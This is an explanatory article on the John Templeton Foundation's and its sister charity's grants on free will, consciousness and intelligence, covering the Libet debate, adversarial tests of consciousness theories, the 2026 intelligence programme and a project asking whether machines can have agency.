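# The John Templeton Foundation's grants on intelligence, minds and AI

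## The foundation, its sister charity and how grants are made

The John Templeton Foundation is a private grantmaker in West Conshohocken, Pennsylvania. The investor Sir John Templeton set it up in 1987 to fund research on what the Templeton charities call the Big Questions. These are basic questions about reality, mind, purpose and value that scientists, philosophers and theologians all work on. The foundation has long funded research on free will, consciousness and the nature of mind, and in 2026 it opened a programme of more than $60 million on intelligence in humans, animals, groups and machines. A separate charity with the same founder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), has also spent large sums on intelligence and consciousness research. Readers often confuse the two, and some published papers acknowledge a "Templeton Foundation" that could be either.

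### Sir John Templeton and the Big Questions

Templeton (1912–2008) came from a small town in Tennessee, studied at Yale and earned a law degree at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar. In 1939 he bought low-priced stock in 104 companies, 34 of them in bankruptcy, and sold it a few years later at a large profit, according to Scientific American's *John Templeton, Philanthropist of Science and Religion, Dead at 95*. He started the Templeton Growth Fund in 1954, and Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Sir John Templeton* credits it with pioneering the globally diversified mutual fund. In the late 1960s he moved to Nassau in the Bahamas and became a British citizen, which partly explains why one of his charities is based there.

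John Templeton was a Presbyterian, according to Christianity Today's obituary, but his giving went well beyond supporting a church. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *About Sir John Templeton* says he was convinced that people still knew very little about the universe, wanted them to keep an open mind about the divine, and thought scientists should apply their tools to spiritual subjects. He wrote tentatively about the search for God, in a passage reprinted in Philanthropy Roundtable's *John Templeton*, that "Perhaps future generations will use scientific methods to speed up the search." In 1972 he started a prize for progress in spiritual matters, deliberately setting its value above that of a Nobel. The foundation followed in 1987 and could pay for the research itself.

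The resulting strategy is broad. *About the Donor*, a notice from ELSI, a research institute in Tokyo, gives the foundation's standard description of itself as supporting work on the Big Questions of human purpose and ultimate reality, with subjects running from complexity, evolution and infinity to forgiveness, love and free will. The notice also mentions Templeton's hope of acquiring "new spiritual information". The mixture of scientific and spiritual subjects annoyed some scientists in his lifetime, and the foundation's influence is still disputed.

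Mind belongs on such a list because anyone who asks what reality is ultimately made of has to ask whether mind is a basic part of it or a late product of certain brains, and anyone who asks about human purpose soon has to ask whether people choose freely. Intelligence belongs there for similar reasons. The John Templeton Foundation's *Intelligence*, the page that introduces the 2026 programme, begins with the old belief, common to many traditions, that humans stand at the centre and summit of the intelligent universe. It contrasts this belief with what biologists have learned about cells, plants and animals, what complexity theorists have learned about swarms and societies, and the growing powers of machines. Some of the page's questions would fit any science agency's call for proposals, but not the one closest to Templeton's original interest, which is whether intelligence might be "written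 into the fabric of reality itself".

### Money, funding areas and the route to a grant

The John Templeton Foundation reports an endowment of $4 billion at the end of 2025, up from $3.4 billion two years earlier, and total giving of $150 million during 2025. It has made 5,049 grants since 1987 and now has a staff of 55. The foundation put its average grant at $730,000 as of the end of 2023. Arizona State University's *John Templeton Foundation Grant Program*, a notice for the university's own researchers, cites a commercial grants database that gives a much lower average of $317,378, with a range from $5,000 to $15 million. The two averages presumably cover different sets of grants, and the foundation's own figure is safer to use.

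The foundation makes its grants through six funding areas:

- Character Virtue Development, for work on moral, civic, intellectual and "performance" virtues
- Individual Freedom & Free Markets, for education, research and outreach on free competition and entrepreneurship
- Life Sciences, for research on the fundamental structures of the biological world
- Mathematical & Physical Sciences, for research on the basic concepts of physical reality
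- Public Engagement, for media content, thought leadership and campus programmes
- Religion, Science, & Society, for research on the religious, spiritual and cultural sides of human life

None of the six funding areas has "mind" or "AI" in its title. A study of animal cognition would most naturally go to Life Sciences, and a theologian's project on AI to Religion, Science, & Society. A physicist working on how goal-directed behaviour arises in matter might apply under Mathematical & Physical Sciences. Applicants choose the area themselves, and staff may move a proposal to another, so anyone who wants to know what the foundation spends on work about minds has to search all six.

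Applicants to the John Templeton Foundation first submit an Online Funding Inquiry, a short outline of the project, and the foundation then invites a minority of them to write a full proposal. According to its *Grant Calendar*, inquiries for the 2026 cycle were due by 15 July, and applicants heard by 9 October whether they were invited. Most full proposals were due on 4 December 2026, and the foundation will answer them by 9 July 2027, almost a year after the first deadline.

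Perhaps one inquiry in thirty leads to a grant. The foundation counts more than 6,000 inquiries in 2026, and $150 million a year would pay for roughly 200 grants at $730,000 each. This estimate is crude because the three figures come from three different years, and the new intelligence programme may well have raised the number of inquiries in 2026.

The John Templeton Foundation's terms favour new projects over long-running ones. According to its *Grant FAQ*, grants often run for up to three years, rarely for five, and never for longer. A team that wants to renew a grant of more than $260,000 (or $234,800, if it began before 2022) must either wait seven years or show how other funders will cover more than half the cost of the next phase. Individuals and for-profit companies generally cannot apply. Overhead, the share a university takes for its general costs, may not exceed 15 per cent of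 direct expenses.

Money from TWCF or the Templeton Religion Trust, the third of Sir John's charities, does not count towards that half. Although the foundation treats its sister charities as separate bodies with their own budgets, it will not let a project rely on Templeton money alone. A research field that starts with one of its grants has to find other funders within a few years.

### The Templeton World Charity Foundation

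Sir John established the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) in Nassau to pursue his aims "on a truly global basis", according to its *A World Alive with Brilliance*. TWCF's charter also has a Big Questions heading, which receives more than 60 per cent of the charity's resources, according to its *Core Funding Areas*. This shared vocabulary is one reason people confuse the two charities.

| | John Templeton Foundation | TWCF |
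|---|---|---|
| Seat | West Conshohocken, Pennsylvania | Nassau, the Bahamas |
| Programmes | Six funding areas, with an intelligence programme across all six from 2026 | Core funding areas from Sir John's charter, the largest of them Big Questions |
| Main grants on minds | Free will, consciousness and philosophy of mind; more than $60 million for work on intelligence | Diverse Intelligences, from 2016; $30 million for research on consciousness |

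Templeton World Charity Foundation announced Diverse Intelligences in 2016 as a major investment. It covers the study of intelligence in people, animals, groups, simpler living systems and machines. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Diverse Intelligences* lists three goals: to map the forms of intelligence found in nature, to find ways to nourish human intelligence (including its moral and spiritual sides), and to encourage "practical and positive engagement" with AI. One grantee, Laurance Doyle of the SETI Institute, studies the songs of humpback whales, partly because of an interest in communication beyond Earth.

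That programme is now winding down. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *TWCF Launches Three Global Diverse Intelligences Research Hubs* (2025) describes three hubs, announced in October 2025 with nearly $2.8 million between them, that are meant to keep the community together after the grants stop. Tom Griffiths, Tania Lombrozo and Sarah-Jane Leslie lead the Princeton hub, which compares human and artificial minds and plans, among other things, to adapt the methods psychologists use on people and animals to evaluate AI systems. Andrew Barron directs the hub at Macquarie University in Australia, which covers the evolution of cognition and institutional responses to AI. Josep Call and Amanda Seed lead the third hub, at St Andrews, which works with Indiana University on subjects from swarm cognition to artificial general intelligence and will host the field's summer institute. University of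 St Andrews' *Funding success for the Global Centre for Diverse Intelligences* (2025) puts its award from TWCF at $1.19 million, which leaves about $1.6 million for the other two. These are modest sums for sustaining a field, and half of the St Andrews money will be passed on as seed grants.

### Testing theories of consciousness against each other

TWCF's other large programme on minds is a $30 million commitment to consciousness research. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that scientists still take more than 20 theories of consciousness seriously, and TWCF wanted to reduce that number. It uses adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories meet at a workshop and look for an experiment for which their theories predict different results. If they find one, they write down in advance what each theory predicts and what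 would count as failure, and researchers with no stake in either theory collect the data.

Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* lists the results of six efforts at adversarial collaboration, beginning with a workshop in March 2018. Five led to funded projects. The other was a meeting at the University of Arizona, where the group could not identify a suitable experiment to test Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's quantum account of consciousness against integrated information theory.

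Integrated information theory was also in the first project to report. Giulio Tononi, who proposed it, equates consciousness with a network's power to affect itself as an irreducible whole. Supporters of the theory look for the physical basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex. The rival theory was global neuronal workspace theory, which Bernard Baars developed and Stanislas Dehaene later championed. On this view, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts the information widely in a sudden burst called ignition, and this requires the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead.

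*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature in April 2025, reports the main results. The researchers showed 256 participants clearly visible faces, objects, letters and false letters for between half a second and a second and a half. They recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetoencephalography in 102, and with electrodes inside the skull in 34 patients with epilepsy. Supporters of the two theories had agreed on three predictions, about where the brain holds the content of an experience, how activity lasts while the experience lasts, and which regions synchronise. On the first, software could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy using signals from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent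 using signals from the prefrontal cortex, but it could reliably tell which way a face was turned only from the back. On the second, some electrodes at the back stayed active for as long as the image was shown, as integrated information theory predicts, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes in the main analysis showed the bursts at both onset and offset that workspace theory predicts. On the third, neither theory's prediction held on the agreed measure, and the lack of sustained synchrony at the back of the cortex was the most direct evidence against integrated information theory. An exploratory measure gave workspace theory some support. The consortium declined to say that either theory had won.

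That falls short of the "decisive, field-transformative evidence" for one theory and against the other that TWCF had hoped for in its grant record, *Accelerating Research on Consciousness*. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later paper, argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements, because other theories share several of the failed predictions. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tested where in the brain the theories place consciousness and largely did not test their mathematical or computational cores. This limits what the experiment can show about machines, because a computer has no prefrontal cortex and any judgment about whether one could be conscious would have to rest on those cores. Liad Mudrik, who co-leads the project, says in TWCF's *COGITATE* (2025) that the work might help to show which systems are conscious, but that its immediate use is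 in evaluating the two theories.

Other rounds are under way. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from the brain in ways they rarely can in people. Another TWCF project tests integrated information theory against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly guesses the causes of its sensations. One of its experiments, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, tests for distortions in how people see space around the eye's blind spot.

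### Which Templeton?

TWCF funded the 256-person test through grant 0389, which Lucia Melloni of the Max Planck Society led from September 2019 to August 2024. The University of Birmingham's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* and McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness* name TWCF as the funder, but *The Consciousness of Neuroscience* attributes the test to "the Templeton Foundation". *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, a paper about a $7.5 million grant for evolutionary biology, uses that phrase to mean the Pennsylvania foundation.

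Funding notes usually identify grants more exactly than the body of a paper does. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, a theoretical paper on consciousness, lists John Templeton Foundation grant 61780. *Protocol for synthesizing, implanting, and using polydimethylsiloxane as skull replacement in mice* lists Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF) grant TWCF0646. Some research has money from all three Templeton charities. *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples* lists grant 61665 from the John Templeton Foundation, 1308 from the Templeton Religion Trust and 0605 from TWCF.

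In these examples, the foundation's grant numbers have five digits and TWCF's have four, but the Templeton Religion Trust also uses four, so the number alone may not identify the charity. Readers should check the funding note for both the charity's full name and the grant number before counting a study as funded by the foundation.

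## Free will, consciousness and philosophy of mind, up to 2024

The foundation has spent far more on free will than on consciousness. Sir John Templeton believed that people have free will, and much else on the foundation's list of subjects depends on it, since it is hard to see how anyone could deserve praise, need forgiveness or answer to God without some power to choose. From the 1980s onwards, some neuroscientists argued that the brain commits to an action before the person is aware of deciding. The Immanent Frame's *$4.4 million for free will* (2010) reports that the foundation named "Finding Free Will" as its funding priority for 2010. The foundation also made a large grant to a philosopher who thought the neuroscientists had drawn the wrong conclusion.

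### Big Questions in Free Will

Alfred Mele of Florida State University received $4.4 million over four years to lead the project, Big Questions in Free Will. He had already criticised the neuroscience in his 2009 book Effective Intentions. According to Florida State University's *Al Mele of Philosophy to lead $4.4 million private grant*, Mele planned to pass about $3.4 million of the award to other researchers around the world. The remaining $1 million or so would pay for a postdoctoral position, research colloquia, a summer seminar and writing prizes.

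Scientists could apply for six-figure sums to run experiments, according to The Fortnightly Review, and Filosofia.fi's *Big Questions in Free Will* (2010) carried a call that also invited philosophers and theologians to apply. The university's announcement gave the subject as "Free Will: Human and Divine", so theology was part of the plan from the start. Religion News Service's *Researchers probe whether ‘free will’ exists* listed the candidate causes of human action as free will, genetics, environment, God "or something else". The project also attracted less scholarly attention, and Mele told a journalist that he had taken steps to avoid crank calls.

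When the university announced the grant, Mele did not promise an answer, saying, "It's not as if in four years, we are going to know." The project's best-known product is probably his short book for general readers, Free (2014), which argues only that science hasn't disproved free will. Mele also edited Surrounding Free Will (2015), a collection of papers by philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists.

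### Libet's experiment and Mele's reply

Much of the argument goes back to Benjamin Libet, a physiologist in San Francisco who published his main results in 1983. Libet asked people to flex a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it while they watched a dot circle a clock face about every two and a half seconds. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movement.

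When people had not planned the movement ahead, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but they reported becoming aware of the urge only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain had started the action roughly a third of a second before the person knew of it. He thought the person could still consciously veto the movement in the time that remained. Others went further and suggested, in the John Templeton Foundation's summary, that many apparently conscious decisions are stories people tell themselves after the fact.

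Mele accepts that something happens in the brain 550 milliseconds before the movement, but he objects that nobody has shown it to be a decision. It might be an urge, preparation for a decision, or one of several causes that make a decision more likely. Reaction times give this reading some support. When people wait for a signal to make a movement they have already chosen, they move a little over 200 milliseconds after the signal. If an intention to move immediately takes about that long to produce a movement, the intention in Libet's experiment probably formed at about the time people said it did.

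A single readiness potential is too faint to see against the brain's other activity, so Libet averaged many trials, aligning them by the moment the muscle moved. This method would have missed any trials in which the activity built up but no movement followed. Without those trials, researchers cannot tell whether the early activity commits a person to moving.

Mele's last point is that what Libet found for wrist flexes may not hold for a different kind of decision, such as whether to take a job. Libet's participants had no reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than two seconds later, and they had already agreed to do it at some point. These points don't prove that people have free will, but they show a gap in one widely cited argument against it, and the last one can be tested.

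### Choices that matter and the Maoz project

Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik reported such a test in 2019. They showed participants pairs of charity names and asked them to press a key to choose one. In some blocks of trials the choice mattered, because the chosen charity could receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In other blocks both charities would receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed, so the choice was arbitrary, like the wrist movements in Libet's experiments.

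The researchers analysed recordings from 18 people and found the usual readiness potential before arbitrary choices, but it was largely absent before choices that mattered. In the computer model they used to explain this, when there is no reason to prefer either option, random fluctuations in brain activity drift upwards until they cross a threshold and set off a movement. Averaging backwards from the movement makes this drift look like a deliberate build-up. When people have reasons, their values drive the choice and the fluctuations have much less influence.

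Eighteen people is a small sample for establishing that a signal is absent. The finding also only partly supports the case for free will. If the readiness potential does not precede important decisions, Libet's result has little bearing on them, but another unconscious process could still determine those decisions before the person is aware of them.

A much larger project on the same problem began that year. The foundation gave Maoz, a computational neuroscientist at Chapman University in California, $5.34 million, and the Fetzer Institute added $1.7 million. Seventeen neuroscientists and philosophers planned four years of experiments to find neural markers that distinguish conscious from unconscious decisions, and deliberate from arbitrary ones. Maoz chose people who disagreed about how much conscious intentions guide behaviour. John-Dylan Haynes of the Charité hospital in Berlin and Mark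 Hallett of the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke doubted that they do much. Maoz was more confident that they do, as was Mudrik, who also co-leads TWCF's test of two theories of consciousness.

In 2008 Haynes and his colleagues reported that they could use brain scans to predict which of two buttons a person would press, several seconds before the person reported deciding. The predictions were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so the scans may have picked up a slight bias towards one button rather than a decision.

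According to the foundation, a neural record of a decision would count against free will if its timing differed significantly from the person's own account of when they decided. This test is reasonable only if researchers can first say which neural event is the decision, and Mele and Libet's followers disagree about that. The search for markers therefore matters more than another comparison of timings.

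### Other awards on the mind

With his second large grant, Mele moved from studying free will to studying the philosophy and science of self-control. Florida State University (2014) announced the three-year, $4.5 million project. Jonathan Cohen of Princeton University received $3 million in 2015 to study "the Human Capacity for Cognitive Control" and $5 million in 2019 to study "the Human Capacity for Autonomy". Together with Big Questions in Free Will and the Maoz project, these grants total about $22 million.

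The foundation also paid for philosophers and neuroscientists to learn each other's subjects. It says the two groups study many of the same questions but rarely work together or even understand each other. To address this, it granted almost $1.9 million to Duke University, where Felipe De Brigard and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong planned summer seminars. *A Fascinating Meeting of the Minds, On Templeton's Dime* (2014) describes 15-day seminars with 20 participants, who would exchange knowledge, present to the public and then form teams to compete for research money. In Latin America, Santiago Amaya and Manuel Vargas received $1.2 million for work on free will, agency and responsibility.

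Awards on consciousness and the philosophy of mind were smaller. The John Templeton Foundation's grant database includes these six, which total $4.9 million:

| Year | Project | Leaders | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | New directions in the study of the mind | Tim Crane, Cambridge | $1,615,072 |
| 2016 | The mind-body problem and conservation laws | James Pitts, Cambridge | $200,864 |
| 2017 | Mind, brain and consciousness during death | Sam Parnia, New York University | $1,820,606 |
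| 2019 | Towards understanding a unified mind | Yair Pinto and Victor Lamme, Amsterdam | $805,520 |
| 2022 | Panpsychism and pan(en)theism | Philip Goff and Andrei Buckareff, Durham | $206,438 |
| 2023 | Concepts of God in Indian traditions and a theistic theory of consciousness | Ricardo Silvestre and Benedikt Göcke, Brazilian Association for the Philosophy of Religion | $259,632 |

None of the six titles mentions machines, but several of the projects concern questions that a view about machine minds would depend on. Goff defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, present in some very simple form throughout nature. A panpsychist cannot rule out conscious computers because silicon is the wrong material, but still has to explain why some collections of particles have a single mind and others, such as a table, do not. Pinto came to a related problem by studying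 patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. He had argued that such patients keep one consciousness even though their perception is divided, which is hard to reconcile with theories that link a single mind to an integrated brain.

Parnia's research is the most likely of the six to meet skepticism. Some cardiac arrest survivors remember seeing or hearing things while their hearts had stopped, and a few describe watching from above. Parnia's team, funded partly by the foundation, tested such reports by displaying images on a tablet near the patient's head and playing the names of fruits through headphones. The results, published in 2023, covered 567 cardiac arrests in hospital. Of the 53 patients who survived, 28 were well enough to be interviewed, and 11 of those had memories that suggested some awareness. Nobody identified the image, and one patient identified the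 sounds.

The team also recorded brain activity resembling that of conscious people as late as an hour into resuscitation, though doctors had assumed that the brain shuts down much sooner. This activity could explain some of the memories, since the brain was still working, and it is not evidence that a mind can leave the body.

Pitts studied an old objection to dualism, the belief that the mind is not physical. According to the objection, a non-physical mind that moved the body would add energy to the physical world and so break the law that energy is conserved. Pitts replied that the law holds only where the underlying physics works the same way at all times. A mind that acted at particular moments would break this symmetry, so a dualist would not expect energy to be conserved there. Insisting that it must be conserved assumes that dualism is false. Pitts also examined general relativity,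 which some dualists had hoped would help them, and found that it tends to exclude this kind of mental influence, at least in the simplest models.

### Closer to Truth

The foundation has also paid to bring such arguments to a general audience. Robert Lawrence Kuhn's interview series Closer to Truth, on television and online, puts questions about the cosmos, consciousness and God to scientists, philosophers and theologians. Kuhn's production body, the Kuhn Foundation, received four grants between 2015 and 2020:

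- $199,028 in 2015 for outreach and marketing
- $216,972 in 2017 for episodes and web videos on philosophical and analytic theology
- $267,817 in 2017 for finishing and distributing programmes on fine-tuning, the apparent suitability of the laws of physics for life
- $1,323,350 in 2020 for a series on the philosophy of biology

The total is about $2 million, none of it specifically for programmes on machine consciousness, but Kuhn has covered the subject with guests who disagree sharply. John Searle held that running a program could never be enough for a mind, because a program only manipulates symbols without understanding them. David Chalmers sees no reason in principle why silicon organised like a brain could not support consciousness. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expects people to accept machines as conscious once they behave convincingly enough. A viewer could not tell from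 these guests which answer the foundation preferred, if any.

### The dispute over influence

Critics of the foundation worry that its money draws attention to conclusions that religious people would welcome, and gives those conclusions scientific respectability they might otherwise lack. They seldom accuse its grantees of inventing results. In a 2014 review of Mele's Free, the philosopher Daniel Dennett broadly agreed with Mele about the experiments but thought readers should bear in mind who had paid for the work. The physicist Sean Carroll has refused the foundation's money because he objects to its aim of bringing science and religion closer together.

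The foundation responds that it follows the evidence. John Churchill, who directed its philosophy and theology programmes, said when announcing the Maoz project that Sir John Templeton believed in free will but was committed to "whatever conclusions the evidence supports, even if it meant revising his beliefs". Mele told Religion News Service that it was quite possible to gather evidence one way or another.

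The foundation has the stronger case on results. Mele's view of Libet is convenient for religious believers, but Dennett, an outspoken atheist, had criticised Libet's reasoning years before the grant. The funder's wishes aren't needed to explain a view that people with the opposite wishes also reach. No one saw Parnia's hidden images, and Pitts found a new difficulty for dualism. Maoz put two prominent sceptics on the team, which would make it hard to bias the experiments without someone objecting. The foundation also gave $595,917 in 2022 to Neil Levy, a philosopher who has argued that luck leaves no room for free will, although the grant was for work on whether humans are rational.

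The critics have a stronger case about which questions get money. In 2017 the foundation gave Daniel von Wachter and Alexander Batthyany $1.3 million for a project on "The Openness of the Universe for Free Will and Special Divine Action". In 2014 Patrick Todd of Edinburgh received $163,271 to study free will together with divine providence and human relationships with God. Most science agencies would not consider either proposal. The foundation is open about its interest in such subjects, and funding a theological question does not settle the answer, but it does mean that more philosophers work on it.

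The size of the grants adds to this effect. A dean at Florida State described Mele's first award as "extraordinarily large" for the humanities, where a scholar may need little more than a salary and a library. Mele's project then awarded more than three-quarters of the money to recipients it chose. This kept the foundation at a distance from individual results, but it also gave Mele, who had already published his opinion of the neuroscience, unusual influence over what others in the field could afford to study.

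## Research on intelligence and agency, and the $60 million programme of 2026

The free will grants were about human choices. The foundation has also paid for work on the more basic problem of how anything made of molecules comes to have goals. A bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to be trying to get somewhere, though nobody thinks it deliberates. Biologists constantly describe organisms as having purposes, but many are uneasy about it because purpose suggests a designer, or a future event that causes a present one.

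A foundation-funded project at the University of Minnesota, led by the philosopher Alan Love, brought philosophers and biologists together to make talk of function, directionality and agency more exact. Function is what a part is for, as a heart is for pumping blood. Directionality is the tendency of a process to reach the same end by different routes, as when an embryo develops normally after an injury. Agency is a system's capacity to form its own goals and act on them.

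Natural selection explains function fairly well. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood and those ancestors left offspring. This explanation isn't limited to living things. Training an AI system also keeps the internal settings that produce good results, so a part of a trained network might have a function in much the same sense. Agency is harder to explain this way, because an organism seems to pursue its own goals as well as having parts that serve it.

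### The summer institute

The Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute at St Andrews in Scotland trains young researchers to study minds of many kinds. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), which began its own programme on diverse intelligences in 2016, was its first funder. TWCF's *Diverse Intelligences Summer Institute* lists $233,342 for a two-week pilot, under a grant that ran from April 2018 to March 2019. Jacob Foster of the University of California directed it.

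A much larger award of $2,660,958 followed, running from December 2018 to November 2021. According to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Building a Community of Practice in Diverse Intelligences*, it was to pay for annual month-long institutes, each with 40 academics and five "storytellers" who would convey the ideas in creative work. Foster's team also planned to map the new field using publication records and to study how TWCF's funding had affected it.

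The John Templeton Foundation later made its own grant, which it says pays for a three-week institute with the same mix of 40 academics and five storytellers, small grants for pilot data or computing time, and larger ones for the best projects that participants devise. The grant also supports a fortnightly podcast, Many Minds, and an event to introduce possible funders to leading researchers. The event may matter most, now that TWCF's programme is ending and the foundation expects other funders to take over.

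### What the foundation asked for in 2026

The foundation first called its new programme the Intelligence Venture, and Arizona State University's *Two funding paths from John Templeton Foundation* (2026) still used that name on 30 April. By October, the website menu beside the foundation's *Why Bother Thinking When Machines Can Think Better?* (2026) listed the programme as the Future of Intelligence, under a new heading, Templeton Futures. It is the only programme under that heading so far, though the plural "Futures" suggests that others will follow.

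The budget of more than $60 million over three years is about $20 million a year, or 13 per cent of what the foundation gave away in 2025. Recent grants have been larger than the $730,000 average the foundation reported for 2023. The grants outside Life Sciences listed in the foundation's *New Grants H1 2025* average about $1.6 million. At that size, the budget would pay for roughly 40 projects.

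The John Templeton Foundation divides the subject into four themes:

- The Story of Intelligence, on how religions, philosophies, books and films have understood intelligence, and how it relates to agency, consciousness and personhood
- The Diversity of Intelligence, on the forms it takes in cells, animals and machines
- The Plurality of Intelligence, on what groups can do that their members cannot, from bee colonies to prediction markets
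- The Future of Intelligence, on artificial superintelligence and on enhancing human minds through brain implants or genetic changes

The fourth theme has the same name as the whole programme. In describing it, the foundation mentions both hopes of abundance and fears of extinction, and asks "whose hand should be on the wheel?" It does not say there whether it wants AI development to go faster or slower.

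Applicants still had to apply through one of the six funding areas, whose priorities differed greatly. Life Sciences came closest to the question of machine minds. The John Templeton Foundation named agency, consciousness and intelligence as that area's priorities among "emergent properties", meaning properties of a whole system that its parts do not explain. It sought ways to measure them in organisms, synthetic systems and AI models. It preferred projects that used real biological data and made testable predictions over those that relied on simulation alone. Applicants studying intelligence or consciousness in artificial systems could include ethical analysis, but could spend no more than 20 per cent of the budget on it.

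The same area invited proposals for new kinds of technological intelligence, including genetic circuits that learn and AI models with "self-improvement loops". Mathematical & Physical Sciences also directed applicants who wanted to advance AI's capacities to the programme. The fourth theme is neutral about the pace of AI, but some of the money could help to speed it up. None of the six areas asked for technical AI safety research, work on making AI systems behave as intended and detecting when they do not.

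Otherwise, Mathematical & Physical Sciences considered only searches for new physics and for signs of alien technology. The foundation's *Mathematical & Physical Sciences* mentions laser pulses, giant engineering works and relics left in the solar system as possible signs, and acknowledges that such searches are unlikely to succeed. Applicants searching for alien technology had to explain how they would deal with false positives. Grants could reach $2.5 million.

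Three other areas focused more on how people respond to AI. In Religion, Science, & Society, the John Templeton Foundation wanted theologians and philosophers to apply older ideas of intelligence to recent research, and it offered up to $2.5 million for large collaborations. In Character Virtue Development, it asked, among other things, about the moral consequences of handing judgment or care to intelligent systems. In Individual Freedom & Free Markets, it asked whether the institutions of classical liberalism could cope with artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The foundation was stricter in Public Engagement, where it said that proposals for films, podcasts, events and other content should be about intelligence.

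### The launch and the first awards

The programme launched publicly on 3 October 2026, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *'Intelligence Everywhere' to Bring Together Scientists and Filmmakers in Santa Monica* (2026). Inquiries had closed in July, so the evening served to publicise the programme, not to recruit applicants. *Intelligence Everywhere* (2026), by Big Think, the media company that produced the event, describes more than 300 guests, glowing sculptures, and music made from the electrical activity of plants.

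Four of the six talks were by researchers who study animals or cooperation: Diana Reiss on marine mammals, Felicity Muth on bees, Dora Biro on collective intelligence and Athena Aktipis on cooperation in evolution. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google spoke about AI, and the screenwriter Jon Spaihts imagined a future with many other intelligences. Videos of the talks drew more than 2.1 million views in a week. Reiss's talk on dolphins accounted for 1.8 million of these and Muth's for 230,000, leaving perhaps 100,000 for the other four, including the one on AI.

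The John Templeton Foundation has yet to make awards from the 2026 open call, since most full proposals were due only in December. In August 2026 it had web pages for two other relevant projects, "Do brain organoids dream of cellular sheep?" (organoids are small clumps of lab-grown tissue) and "The organellar interaction web", on agency inside cells. Heinzekehr, in *John Templeton Foundation awards Institute for Ethics and the Common Good*, reports a $2.04 million grant for university courses, and the University of Oxford reports a £1.6 million grant for theological research on AI. None of these grants has been firmly linked to the $60 million programme.

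The clearest candidate for a grant under the programme is $4.2 million awarded to the University of Rochester in New York State for work that closely matches the programme's themes. But the grant must have come through an earlier round or a separate route, because the university announced it on 30 June, two weeks before inquiries closed, and did not describe it as part of the programme.

### Can a machine want something?

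The Rochester grant pays for a three-year Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence, led by the physicist and computer scientist Gourab Ghoshal. The University of Rochester's *Can AI want something?* (2026) lists partners at Dartmouth College, the Santa Fe Institute, the universities of Auckland and British Columbia, and the Basque Foundation for Science. The researchers want to know how living things generate and pursue goals, and whether agency in AI has limits. They will work on the philosophy of agency and meaning, mathematical models of how autonomous systems arise and sustain themselves, and a theory of "semantic information".

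Santa Fe Institute's *New Awards* lists an $826,454 proposal, "The Emergence of Agentic Intelligence: The Physics of Life, Autonomy, and Meaning", under Chris Kempes, David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. This appears to be the institute's part of the work, and the amount is about a fifth of the total. Mitchell and Krakauer also have $246,689 from TWCF, through Indiana University, for a project on diverse intelligences, so the two Templeton charities are supporting some of the same people.

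Ghoshal starts from the idea that "capability isn't the same thing as agency". A system can solve very hard problems without having any problems of its own. Adam Frank, an astrophysicist on the team, similarly describes intelligence as knowing which problems you need to solve. An organism has problems because it must find food, avoid being eaten and repair itself to stay alive, whereas somebody else sets the problems for a chess program.

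Semantic information is an attempt to measure this difference. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed the measure in 2018, and Ghoshal, Frank and colleagues applied it to a simulated foraging creature in 2023. In ordinary information theory, a system has information about its surroundings whenever its state is correlated with theirs, even if the correlation is useless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count only the information the system needs to keep existing. They compare how well the system survives as it is with how well it would survive if some of the correlations were scrambled and nothing else changed. The fall in survival is the value of the scrambled information. The amount of semantic information is the least information the system could keep and still survive equally well.

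Suppose a creature lives in water where food is equally likely to be on its left or right, and the water is equally likely to be warm or cool. The creature senses both perfectly, which gives it two bits of information (one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely). It has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the day if it swims towards the food and 30 per cent if it swims away. The temperature does not affect its chance of survival.

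Scrambling the organism's sense of temperature leaves its chance of survival at 90 per cent. Scrambling its sense of where the food is makes it swim the right way only half the time, which lowers its chance of survival to 60 per cent. Of its two bits, only the one about food is semantic information, and it adds 30 percentage points to the organism's chance of survival.

If the food sense is partly scrambled, so that it is right 80 per cent of the time, it carries only about 0.28 of a bit, but the creature still survives 78 per cent of the time (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). It has lost 72 per cent of its information about food but only 40 per cent of the survival benefit. The effect was sharper in the 2023 forager simulation, where sensor noise made little difference to the forager's expected lifetime up to a threshold, then shortened it steeply.

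### Does the argument rule out machine agency?

A chatbot does badly on this test. Scrambling the user's question makes the answer worse but doesn't change the file containing the trained model. The model has an enormous amount of information about the world, but none of it helps keep the model in existence during a conversation. If agency requires having something at stake, as the Rochester team suspects, today's chatbots seem to lack agency.

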